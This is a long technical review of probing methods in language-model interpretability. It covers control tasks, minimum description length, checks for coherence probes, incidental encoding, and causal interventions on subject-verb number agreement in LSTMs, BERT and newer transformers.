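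| 1–10 | 0 | 0.50 | 10.0 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| 11–20 | 10 | 0.80 | 3.2 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| 21–40 | 20 | 0.90 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 14.7 |
| 41–80 | 40 | 0.95 | 3.0 | 0.80 | 12.9 |
| Total | | | 19.2 | | 47.6 |

Sending the labels without a probe would take 80 bits. The code is longer for B than for A because the probe for B needed many more examples. After training on all 80 texts, the two probes might be equally accurate on new ones, so a study reporting only final accuracy would not show this difference.

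Voita and Titov compared probe accuracy on ELMo with code length, the number of bits needed to send the labels. On ELMo's layer of fixed word vectors, a large probe was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's arbitrary labels (96.3%) than on the real tags (93.7%), but the arbitrary labels took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real tags. Across ten versions of the experiment with probes of different sizes, ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order eight times, while ranking them by code length gave the right order every time.

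Code length also separates trained from untrained models more clearly than accuracy does. One task was to decide whether two expressions, such as "the followers" and "they", refer to the same people. A probe scored 92.9% on ELMo's first layer and 90.7% on a version with random weights above the word vectors. The code lengths were 51 and 65 kilobits.

A second method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights as well as the labels. As a by-product, it removes units the probe doesn't need. On the layer of word vectors, it cut two hidden layers of 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for the real tags, and to 214 and 137 for the arbitrary labels. Voita and Titov got similar results from the variational and online codes. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the online code usually gives the tighter estimate, and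 it needs only an ordinary probe retrained several times.

A short code shows that the labels follow some simple pattern in the hidden states, but doesn't identify the pattern. In the stories about Megan and the apple, the number of earlier apples may well be easier to learn than coherence. Description length therefore guards against memorisation but not against a property that merely correlates with coherence.

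### Checks for a coherence probe

Control tasks don't transfer directly to coherence. As Belinkov notes, they suit properties of single words, and it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences. "Dog" occurs hundreds of times and can have the same arbitrary label each time, whereas a story normally occurs once. Matched stories need a different set of checks:

| Check | Rival explanation it excludes |
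|---|---|
| Keep all versions of a story together, in either training or test | The probe learned cues that work only within one story |
| Shuffle the labels within each story family and repeat the whole analysis | The score comes from flexible fitting or from picking the best of many results |
| Shuffle the labels among hidden states at the same position | The probe only estimates how far into the text a state lies |
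| Apply the probe to an untrained copy of the model | The words and the architecture are enough without any training |
| Train a classifier on word overlap alone | Repeated words give the answer away |
| Train a classifier on surprisal alone | The probe only detects that a word was unexpected |
| Test the probe on a new trigger word | The probe learned something tied to one word, such as "again" |

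#### Families and shuffled labels

In the one-person story about Megan, the words "yellow apple" occur in both coherent versions and in neither incoherent one. If one coherent version were in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe could classify the second correctly by memorizing those two words. Keeping all four versions in the same set removes this cue. The other stories don't provide a similar one, because they involve quite different events, which Takmaz and colleagues describe as including buying, drawing and interviewing.

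For the shuffled-label check, a researcher randomly reassigns the four labels among the four versions, separately for each story. Each story still has one version with each label, so its topic still gives no clue to the label. A probe trained on these labels should score 25% on average on new stories, but the best of many attempts will score higher. Repeating the Dutch study's 40 training passes with shuffled labels would show how much of its probe's margin over 25% came from reporting the best pass.

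The reassignment has to differ from story to story. If a researcher swapped the labels of apple–pear and pear–apple in every family, the new labels would still mark real differences between the texts, and a probe could learn them. Such a swap can still be useful as a comparison. Suppose one probe predicts whether Megan ate an apple and another predicts whether the fruit she left was an apple. If the hidden states recorded only the number of apples, both probes would do equally well. If the first did clearly better, that would suggest that the states distinguish the fruit she ate from the fruit she left.

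#### Position

Position becomes a problem when a probe reads many states from the same text. If we label each word of a story by whether the story has already become incoherent, late words will be labelled "incoherent" more often than early ones, so a probe could beat chance just by estimating how much text came before.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) faced this problem with written-out reasoning in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They copied each hidden state from a model's step-by-step solution to a question into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. Their probe predicted whether the copied state would lead to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning did so more often than later ones, so position alone helped predict the outcome.

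They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen successful state a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over 25 tasks, the probe reached 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B. They then trained two control probes:

- **One random label per position.** Every state at a given position had the same arbitrary label, so a probe could succeed only by working out the position. The averages were 0.62 and 0.60.
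- **Real labels shuffled within each position.** Each position kept its success rate, but the link between a particular state and its outcome was gone. The averages were 0.55 and 0.53.

The second control is more useful for coherence because it shows how much a probe can gain from some positions having more incoherent labels than others. The real probe beat this control on all 25 tasks in both models, though by only 0.04 for Qwen on the task of judging causes. *Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of artificial tasks, used a similar control that swapped whole sequences of labels between inputs. On a bracket-matching task, the control probe scored about 24%, which is what position alone predicts, while the real probe scored 100%.

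#### Overlap, surprisal and the floor

Shuffling the labels can't show whether a probe relies on a cue like repeated words, because it also breaks the link between the labels and that cue. For this reason, *Excess Separability* (2026), which probes models for signs that they trained on benchmark questions, requires both a control with random labels and the strongest classifier that the researchers can build from surface differences between the two sets of texts. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also combines shuffled labels with a classifier that sees only short strings of characters from the text. A simple word count may be too weak a baseline for a coherence probe, since it misses cues in word order, such as "apple" always coming before "pear".

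Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns such baselines into a scale. The floor is the best score obtainable from a chosen set of simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best score obtainable from the full input. The useful figure is

share of headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg tested this on small transformers that learned to combine the results of several scientific studies. When the data changed, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe's share of the headroom was 78% before the change and 82% after, so the lower score doesn't show that the models' representations got worse. Garg also re-examined four well-known claims about what language models represent: places on a map, the position in a game of Othello, whether a statement is true, and users' personal characteristics. Some of these claims held up when compared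 with a floor computed from the text, but the text itself largely explained others.

By this standard, the Dutch probe's accuracy of 71.88% gives no evidence of information beyond the number of repeated nouns, because counting those nouns would give a floor of 75%.

Subtracting one score from another can still mislead, since a probe and a baseline with equal scores may get different texts right. *Conditional probing* deals with this by training two probes. As *Conditional probing* (2021) explains, the first receives the baseline features with zeros in place of the hidden state, and the second receives both the features and the state. The gain is

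H(label | baseline) − H(label | baseline, state),

with each term estimated from the surprisal of the correct labels. If the state only repeats what the baseline contains, the gain is zero.

Surprisal is a hard baseline to beat. In the stories about Mary the vegetarian, perplexity separated the two versions about as well as the probe did in both of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-based models, so the probe might have detected only that something unexpected had happened. But surprisal may be high because the model has detected the incoherence, and subtracting it would then remove part of what the researcher is looking for. If a probe adds nothing to surprisal, it hasn't been shown to detect anything else, but the model may still be sensitive to coherence.

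#### A new trigger word

A probe trained on stories with "again" can be tested on the stories with "too", which Takmaz and colleagues describe as built in a parallel way. Success would rule out explanations tied to the word "again" or its usual place in a sentence. Repetition could still explain the result, because the critical noun recurs in the same pattern in both sets, so the overlap baseline has to be tested on the "too" stories as well.

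In a larger test of this kind, Mehrafarin and Konstas trained a probe on each of their 25 tasks and tested it on every other task. In both models, the probes beat chance in 587 of 600 task pairs, but the average AUROC dropped to 0.66 and 0.63. This suggests that the tasks share part of a signal, but that much of what a probe learns is specific to its own task. A failure to transfer would be harder to interpret, because a model could encode coherence in different directions for different words.

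### Predicting the state from the text

All these probes go from hidden states to labels. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts the hidden state from a list of known properties. They measure the share of the variation in the states that it fails to explain:

unexplained variance = 1 − R².

They then remove one set of properties, refit the regression and see how much the unexplained variance rises. The increase reflects only what the removed set contributed beyond all the others, so a property gets no credit for being correlated with another one on the list.

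Shen and colleagues used this to test whether syntax is decodable from BERT only because certain words tend to have certain grammatical roles. Removing the syntactic properties from the regression raised the unexplained variance, even though a vector for each word remained. Syntax therefore made its own contribution, though a smaller one than word identity.

The method can also rank properties in the opposite order from probe accuracy, because a property can be easy to decode while accounting for very little of what the hidden states contain. In a model of spoken language, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but speech sounds explained more of the variation in the hidden states than speakers did.

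For the apple stories, the regression could take the form

h ≈ k + A · (earlier apples) + B · (surprisal) + C · (coherent or not),

where k is a constant vector and A, B and C hold the fitted weights. Across the four versions, coherence and the number of earlier apples have a correlation of 0.71. If the hidden states depended on the number of apples alone, an ordinary probe could still predict coherence well above chance, but removing the last term from the regression would make no difference on new stories.

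The one-person Dutch stories provide only 144 texts, too few to estimate the effects of many properties at once, whereas Shen and colleagues had about 180,000 word pieces for BERT. The regression is also linear and controls only for properties that the researcher thought to include. Its results depend on how richly each property is described, so a vector of several hundred numbers per word has an advantage over a single yes-or-no label for coherence.

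### What passing the checks leaves open

The toy model from the first section would pass all of these checks if it had learned to compute b, the number that records coherence, from the meaning of the text. A linear probe could read b in new stories and with new trigger words, and b would explain half of the variation in the hidden state. Word overlap and surprisal could both fail as substitutes for b. But b would have no effect on the probability of "rain".

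A model might be more likely to use a property that is easy to extract. Belinkov cites a study in which models' predictions followed a property more consistently when its description length was short. But that is a correlation across models and properties, so it doesn't establish whether a particular model uses a particular property. Even if a coherence probe passes every check, it shows only that coherence can be decoded from the hidden states, not that the model uses it for any output.

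## Models that encode a property they were not trained to need

Researchers can also control what a model learns from, whereas the checks in the last section leave the model unchanged. If a probe still finds a property that cannot help with anything in training, then high probe accuracy is not a sign that the model needs the property.

### Training on a single tense

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tried this with natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. Tense can matter, since "The shop closed" doesn't follow from "The shop is closing".

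They kept only the 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense is then the same whatever the right answer is, so encoding it doesn't help a model predict the answer. They made two more sets in the same way, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on the same number of ordinary pairs.

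One encoder adds up word vectors, and three are recurrent networks that read each sentence in both directions. After training, Ravichander and colleagues froze the encoders and fitted a probe with one hidden layer to distinguish sentences by tense and number. The words that reveal the label differed between the training and test sentences, so the probe could not succeed by memorising verbs. The table gives the probe's accuracy, in per cent, for the encoder that averages its hidden states, where guessing would score 50%.

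| Word vectors at the start | Training pairs | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | ordinary | 82.93 | 79.53 | 76.11 |
| Pretrained | property held constant | 82.79 | 78.81 | 75.48 |
| Random | ordinary | 63.75 | 68.50 | 63.89 |
| Random | property held constant | 63.07 | 69.12 | 63.77 |

In the first two rows, removing any use for the property hardly changed the result. Across all four encoders and all three properties, the filtered version never trailed by as much as 3 points. On past-tense pairs, the encoder trained only on the past tense was slightly better at inference than the one trained on varied tenses (65.08% against 63.53%).

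The filter relied on a parser whose tense labels matched those in the probing data only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained in the training set. But they could explain the result only if the encoder learned as much about tense from them as it would have from a training set with both tenses freely mixed, which is unlikely.

The encoders started with GloVe vectors, which already reflect how words are used in a large body of other text. When they started with random vectors instead, the tense score with the full set of training pairs fell from 82.48% to 61.40%. Most of the tense information the probe detected therefore came from the earlier training of the word vectors, not from the inference task.

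The last two rows show that the remaining accuracy doesn't depend on whether the property is useful either. It might not even depend on training. Ravichander and colleagues compared their probes with a constant guess but not with an untrained encoder, the baseline discussed in the last section. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), a study of geometric constraints in eight language models, reports that randomly initialised models scored nearly as high as pretrained ones on one property, at 0.676–0.690 compared with 0.718–0.739.

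### A letter with no meaning

In real sentences, a property that doesn't help with a task may correlate with one that does. To rule this out, Ravichander and colleagues invented a task with strings of letters, in which the hypothesis follows from the premise if both begin with the same letter, *a* or *b*. So "ba" follows from "b", but "ab" does not. They then inserted the letter *c* somewhere after the first letter of some strings and tested whether a classifier could tell from the encoder's states which strings contained it.

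| Strings that contain *c* | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| A random half of all strings | 90.3 |
| Premises that begin with *a* | 93.6 |
| Premises and hypotheses that begin with *a* | 91.1 |
| Both strings, whenever the hypothesis follows | 100.0 |

A constant guess scores 50.2%. The encoder solved the inference task perfectly each time. In the first row, *c* is noise, unrelated to the right answer or anything else in the data, yet the classifier detected it in nine out of ten strings.

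The recurrent network's state keeps a trace of reading a *c*, probably because nothing in training penalised this. The state has hundreds of numbers, so it has room for traces that don't interfere with the answer. Encoders with smaller states solved the task equally well but gave lower probe scores, which fits this explanation. In the noise condition, training the encoder to hide the letter from a second classifier didn't remove the trace. At one setting, that classifier scored only 42.7%, but a new one trained afterwards found the letter every time.

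Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied networks that classify images by shape, texture or colour. All three features could be decoded from the upper layers of untrained networks. Training a network to classify one feature made the other two harder to decode, but accuracy stayed above chance, so training discards only some of the information the task does not need.

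### Relations are less likely to survive by accident

These results apply only partly to coherence. Whether a string contains a *c* depends on one letter, and tense often depends on one word, but coherence depends on several parts of a text. As in the earlier example of the woman and the pronoun, a linear probe would fail unless the network had already compared those parts.

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) provide evidence for this distinction in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*. They trained several copies of RoBERTa, which learns to fill in missing words, on books and Wikipedia. They used normal text for one copy and shuffled the words within every sentence for another.

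| Test | Normal text (%) | Scrambled sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe: tense of the main verb | 87.83 | 87.88 |
| Probe: have two neighbouring words been swapped? | 81.82 | 58.37 |
| Model's own choice between singular and plural verb | 91.17 | 58.96 |

The tense probe does not distinguish the two models, although one of them performs near chance on subject-verb agreement. The probe for swapped words does distinguish them, and it tests a relation between words. So a coherence probe should be somewhat less vulnerable to incidental encoding than a tense probe, provided that the coherence labels can't be predicted from single words.

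Scrambling did not fully remove word order from the training text. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, showed that a linear probe on the model trained on scrambled text could identify which of two words came first in a normal sentence with 71.82% accuracy, compared with 80.40% for the model trained on normal text. One reason is that Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into pieces. The pieces of a rare word therefore stayed together in the right order, and the model could learn from them what it means for one piece to follow another.

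### What a language model needs

A language model is also much less suited to this kind of experiment than an inference encoder. It learns to predict all kinds of text, and almost any property of language is likely to help it predict some of it. Coherence, for example, should help it predict what a character does next or how a teacher comments on a confused essay.

*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes filtered-corpus training, in which researchers remove every sentence containing a certain construction from the training data and test whether the model handles it anyway. For example, they might remove all sentences with subjects like "the keys to the cabinet" and then check whether the model prefers "are" after such a subject. This tests the model's output rather than probing its internal representations. Other sentences may still teach the same rule, so removing the examples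 does not necessarily remove the need to learn it. *Under the Influence* (2026), which filtered out as many as 5.6 billion tokens (word pieces), reports that an earlier study removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" and found that transformers learned the pattern from related phrases.

For coherence, the closest equivalent is shuffling the sentences of the training text. Lee, Hudson and colleagues (2020) did this with a model like BERT in *SLM*. The model trained on shuffled sentences scored 90.1 on a question-answering test, compared with 89.8 for one trained on sentences in their original order. These scores don't show whether coherence was still decodable.

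Lee and colleagues also trained a model to put shuffled sentences back in order, a task for which relations between sentences are directly useful. They then froze the model and trained only an output layer to judge whether passages were coherent. Accuracy was 75.4%, compared with 58.9% for ordinary BERT. Training on a task that requires a property can therefore make the property much easier to decode, though a probe can also succeed without such training.

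Sentence order may also help in training for reasons other than coherence. *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora* (2022) took text with shuffled sentences and placed sentences with overlapping content next to each other. This worked better than random order on four of five datasets, a benefit that a model could get from cohesion alone.

### Useful on average, unused here

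Even if information about coherence helps a language model in training, the model may not use it for the output a researcher is interested in. Training lowers the average surprisal over the whole training text. If information about coherence lowered surprisal by 2 bits on one word in 1,000 and had no effect on the others, the average would fall by only 0.002 bits. Over a trillion words, though, the total reduction would be 2 billion bits, so training could well favour computing that information. Because the model applies the same weights at every position, the information may then appear in the hidden states of every text, even though 999 out of 1,000 predictions don't depend on it. A researcher can't determine from the average whether a particular output, such as the surprisal of "apple" after "again" or a rating from 1 to 7, is among those that benefit.

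A property can also matter early in training and become less important later. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) followed learned features, which are directions in the hidden state, through the training of Pythia-1B. At three points in training, they estimated how much each feature contributed to choosing the right verb form. One feature responds to "ans", as in "vans". Of its total contribution over the three points, 53% came at the 1-billion-token point and 15% at the end of training, at 286 billion tokens. Over the same period, more abstract features, such as one for prepositions, became important.

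A model may also encode a property but perform the task by another method. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets of 20 to 40 types. A probe could predict how deeply nested each position was, but deleting the directions the probe had found did not change accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its opening partner lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1. Further interventions suggested that depth does help determine where the model attends. Whether the model counts as using depth therefore depends on which step one examines as well as which output.

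A model may also fail to encode a property that would be useful to it. When two features of an image predicted the label equally well, Hermann and Lampinen's networks mostly learned the one that was easier to decode before training. The other sometimes became harder to decode than it had been before training. If repeated words usually go with coherence, a language model could similarly rely on repetition and learn little about coherence itself.

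### Readable before causal

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) compared decoding and influence over the course of training. The study used six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, each saved at eight points between step 1,000 and the final step, 143,000. The models were tested on four families of tasks with a designated right answer. One family only contrasted two answers, and the other three added misleading surface cues, a conflict with what the model already expected, or interference from a related but wrong pattern.

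Xun fitted a linear probe to predict the target from the hidden states, then added the probe's direction to the state and measured the change in the score of the right answer relative to its strongest competitor. Random directions of the same length provided the comparison:

z = (effect − average effect of random directions) / their standard deviation.

Values between −2 and 2 counted as no effect. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 from step 1,000 onwards in every model. The table shows the AUROC of the models' own answer scores, along with the effect of the probe's direction at the end of training:

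| Pythia model | Own answers, step 1,000 | Own answers, step 143,000 | z, step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.647 | 0.711 | 0.97 |
| 2.8B | 0.534 | 0.968 | −0.56 |
| 6.9B | 0.569 | 0.896 | 0.45 |
| 12B | 0.524 | 0.909 | −0.56 |

Of the 48 combinations of model and training step, 43 showed no effect and four, all early in training, showed a harmful one. The remaining combination, the 12B model at step 8,000, showed a helpful effect (z = 2.49) that was gone by step 16,000. If the probe's direction were no better than a random one, about two of the 48 values would still fall outside the range by chance.

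A lasting causal effect never appeared, although Xun says in the paper's subtitle that representations become readable before they become causal. The lag between the two therefore has no measured end and covers the whole period from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Xun also reports that decoding came first in all 11 cases that followed a certain developmental pattern, but that pattern is defined by the order of events, so the count adds little evidence.

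The null results also don't show that the models didn't use the information. By the end of training, the 12B model usually scored right answers above wrong ones, so something in its hidden states must have carried the relevant information to the output. The experiment shows only that adding the probe's direction at one layer didn't measurably change the answer. Its sensitivity was also limited, since the largest effect anywhere was 0.016 and the noise level in the two largest models was about 0.03. Xun tried adding the direction at several strengths, and the effects remained flat. The decoding results lack a baseline from step 0, so the probes may have relied partly on the wording of the prompts. Tests of Xun's two preregistered hypotheses about when control emerges were inconclusive, and a replication on two OLMo-2 models counted as weak under the study's own rules.

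*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a temporary lag between what a probe can decode from a model and what the model uses in its output. By training step 512 of Pythia-6.9B, a linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether a subject was singular or plural, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. A probe given only the words of the prompt was also near chance. On several tasks, the model's output later caught up with the probe.

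He and colleagues trace part of the output's lag behind the probe to the output layer, which also has to learn. A word's score is the dot product of the hidden state and that word's row of weights, so information in the state affects the choice between two words only once it lies along the difference between their rows. In small models trained from scratch, the output caught up with the probe by step 1,024 at the normal learning rate, but only by step 2,048 when the output layer learned at a quarter of that rate.

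Bayazit and colleagues' results also suggest that Xun's null results depend on the choice of direction. They found features that contributed to verb agreement after 1 billion tokens of training, or about step 500, which is earlier than Xun's first measurement. They selected these features for their estimated effect on the output, whereas Xun selected directions for how well they predicted a label. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates, which come mostly from gradients, don't guarantee a causal relationship.

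The gap between what can be decoded and what affects predictions also varies among fully trained models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looked for directions that link a concept to the broader category it belongs to. In Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, these directions worked fairly well both for decoding the category and for changing the model's word predictions. In Qwen3 14B, they often decoded the category reasonably well but had only a weak effect on the predictions.

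## Reading and changing number agreement inside a model

Researchers have used interventions most thoroughly to study subject-verb agreement. Agreement is much simpler than coherence, but both depend on linking a word to something earlier in the text while ignoring misleading words in between.

In "The price of the tickets rises every year", the verb is singular because its subject, "price", is singular. The plural noun "tickets" is closer to the verb, so a model that relied on the nearest noun would predict "rise". Such a noun is called an attractor, and it has the same role as the uneaten apple in the coherence illusions described earlier. Agreement is convenient for experiments because only one verb form is correct, and researchers can test a model by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two forms.

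### Ten components of a recurrent network

*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) was among the first papers to go from decoding grammatical number to changing it. Its language model had two LSTM layers with 650 units each. An LSTM is a recurrent network that has a memory cell alongside its hidden state. Three gates control how much of the memory the network keeps, how much new information it adds and how much it passes on. The hidden state, memory cell and three gates make five components per layer, or ten in the model.

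They trained a probe on each component, using 1,000 Wikipedia sentences with five words between subject and verb. At every word, the probe had to predict whether the main verb was singular or plural. For testing, they separated sentences in which the model preferred the right verb form from those in which it preferred the wrong one. The table shows the probes' accuracy averaged over word positions, where guessing would score about 0.50:

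| Component | Lower layer, model right | Lower layer, model wrong | Upper layer, model right | Upper layer, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Memory cell | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Forget gate | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Input gate | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Output gate | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

The test sets were small, with roughly 50 to 100 sentences each, but the gap appears in all ten components. The model tends to produce the wrong verb when a probe reads the number less accurately. This is only a correlation, since an unusual sentence might cause both problems separately.

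### A probe for each word position

The probes did best at or just after the subject and the verb, and worse in between. But the model usually chose the right verb form, so it must have kept the subject's number somehow. Giulianelli and colleagues suspected that it stored the number in a different form between the subject and the verb.

To test this, they used a method from neuroscience. They trained a separate probe on the upper memory cell at each position and tested every probe at every position, which gives a grid of accuracies. If a network stored number along one direction at the subject and a different one two words later, each probe would work at its own position and fail at the other. A single probe trained on all positions would do only moderately well, even though the information was present at every position.

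In the test sentences, the subject was at position 0, an attractor at position 3 and the verb at position 6. For sentences the model got right, probes trained between the subject and the verb worked well at each other's positions. Probes trained at the subject or the verb transferred poorly. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that the network uses a short-lived code around the subject and a more stable one afterwards. (A probe at the subject might also rely partly on which noun it is, information that may fade as the sentence continues.)

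For sentences the model got wrong, the probe's accuracy was already lower at the subject and the next word, before the attractor had appeared. The attractor then brought it below 50%. This means that the probe usually predicted the wrong number, as it would if the memory cell now held the attractor's number instead of the subject's. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded instead that the states no longer contained information about number, but in that case accuracy would be about 50%.

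### Nudging the state

Because the errors appeared early, Giulianelli and colleagues intervened at the subject. They ran the network up to that point, stopped it, and applied probes to the hidden states and memory cells. They compared each probe's prediction with the correct grammatical number, changed the state slightly to reduce the probe's error, and let the network read the rest of the sentence as usual.

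For a linear probe with the standard training loss, the change is

h′ = h + η(y − p)w,

where h is the state, w holds the probe's weights, p is the probability the probe gives to "plural", and y is 1 if the right answer is plural and 0 if it is singular. They set the step size η to 0.5. If the subject is plural and the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, the nudge adds only 0.05w. If the probe gives it 0.2, the nudge adds 0.4w. The largest corrections therefore go to the states that the probe reads wrongly.

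In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the network originally gave the incorrect "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". After the nudge, "suggests" was about twice as probable as "suggest", while the probabilities of the words in between hardly changed. Almost all of the difference came from a drop in the probability of "suggest".

They then used an existing test set of 41 natural sentences, each with nine nonsense variants that keep the grammar but replace the words. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the originals and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the variants. They report only percentages, but the size of the test set gives the counts:

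| Sentences | Total | Right before | Right after | Net gain | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41 | 32 | 35 | 3 | 6 |
| Nonsense variants | 369 | 261 | 279 | 18 | 90 |

A net gain of 3 could easily be chance. Even if the nudge corrected three sentences and made none wrong, a sign test would give p = 0.25. The gain of 18 is better evidence, but the variants are not independent, and correcting all the variants of two original sentences would be enough to produce it. Most errors remained, even though the nudge used the correct answer.

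### Did the network already use this information?

Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that their probes pick up features the network uses, not accidental patterns in its states. Some of their results support this. They tested the probes on sentences that were not used in training, and the nudge affected a verb several words later. The nudge also made number easier to decode from the gates, which they had not changed directly, so the network carried the altered information forward.

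But the nudge used the right answer, which the network may not have had. To a first approximation, it changes the network's preference for the plural verb by

η(y − p)(g · w),

where g is the direction in which a small change to the state raises that preference fastest. The nudge helps whenever g · w is positive, meaning that the two directions overlap to some extent. This shows that the network can respond to number information supplied along the probe's direction. It doesn't show how much the network relied on that direction before.

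They report verb accuracy with and without the nudge, and perplexity on a small set of sentences, which hardly changed. They don't report a test with random directions. A fair one would add a random direction of the same length for plural subjects and subtract it for singular ones, so that it also used the right answer. Another useful test would use the original direction to nudge the state towards the wrong number. If the network relied on that direction, it should start making errors on sentences it had handled correctly.

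*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) adapts control tasks to interventions. It keeps the same sentences but replaces the target verb forms with arbitrary words. An intervention specific to number should not carry over to the arbitrary words.

*What if This Modified That?* (2021) describes using gradient descent to change a hidden state until a probe's prediction changes, then checking whether the language model's prediction changes too. If only the probe's prediction changes, the probe may be extracting information from the hidden state in a way that the model does not.

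### Where BERT uses number

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, gave BERT sentences from Wikipedia with the verb masked and compared the probabilities of its two forms. They then erased whatever linear probes could read about number, either at the subject noun or at the masked verb. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy BERT lost:

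| Layer | Number erased at the noun | Number erased at the masked verb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1 |
| 4 | 28 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Removing the same number of random directions cost at most 1 point at these layers, so general damage doesn't explain the losses.

A linear probe can read the noun's number almost perfectly at every layer. But erasing it from the noun at layer 9 or later has no effect on the verb BERT predicts, presumably because BERT has already passed the information on. BERT therefore predicts the verb using the number stored at the noun in layer 4 but not in layer 10.

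The right-hand column shows that erasing the number at the masked verb does almost no harm, even though a probe can read it there by about layer 7. Later layers can still copy the information from elsewhere, so this null result means only that BERT can work without the erased copy.

Lasri and colleagues also found that BERT uses different directions to encode number in nouns and verbs. Erasing the verb directions at the noun did not reduce accuracy, nor did erasing the noun directions at the verb. Blocking attention from the masked verb to the subject across several layers lowered accuracy by only about 10 points. Blocking attention to the subject from every word lowered it by up to 40 points, so much of the information about number must reach the verb through other words.

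### Flipping the number

An intervention that makes a model choose the wrong verb avoids one problem with the 2018 nudge, because the resulting errors can't come from giving the model the right answer. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, did this by fitting a series of linear probes to BERT, each perpendicular to the earlier ones, and moving the hidden states to the other side of them:

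h′ = h − α(λ₁b₁ + … + λₖbₖ).

Each b is a probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and λ is the state's component along it. Setting α to 1 removes these components, and setting it to 2 reverses their sign. The strongest results came from using eight directions with α = 5, which reverses the components and makes them four times as large.

Before the intervention, BERT chose the right verb 91.7% of the time. After Hao and Linzen changed the states at all word positions in layer 8, it chose the wrong verb 84.6% of the time. If this had only damaged the states, accuracy should have fallen towards 50%. The consistent reversal is much stronger evidence that BERT uses these directions.

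Where BERT encoded the subject's number depended on the sentence. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows that the main verb should be singular, and changing the state at that word in layers 0–6 was enough to reverse BERT's choice. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" is also singular, and changing the state at "author" had no effect.

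Hao and Linzen also checked for side effects by changing the states of words that are neither nouns nor verbs. Moving these states along the number directions did not make BERT worse at predicting those words, but moving them along eight random directions multiplied perplexity by about 53 on average.

Gradient methods have more trouble with side effects. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) used gradients through a non-linear probe to reverse the subject's number in BERT. They then used separately trained probes to measure how completely the subject's number had changed and how well the number of another noun, just before the verb, was preserved. On scales from 0 to 1, the best gradient method in the final layer scored 0.89 for the change but only 0.40 for preserving the other noun's number. A linear method similar to Hao and Linzen's scored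 1.00 and 0.72. In layers 1–9, the gradient methods balanced the two measures better.

Giulianelli and colleagues intervened before the attractor appeared, so they could not have altered its number in this way. They could still have changed other information in the state.

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, intervene without a probe by moving the state in the direction that most increases the desired verb's score relative to the other verb's. On Wikipedia sentences with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this method scored 0.87 on a combined measure of the two qualities that Canby and colleagues assessed, against 0.77 for the best probe-based method. It is useful for controlling the output, but in the final layer it will always favour the desired verb, whether or not the original state encoded the subject's number.

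### Newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 extend these tests to larger models that generate text from left to right. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for directions that both vary across sentences and affect the choice between singular and plural verbs. A single such direction in the later layers was enough in six models, from the smallest GPT-2 to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

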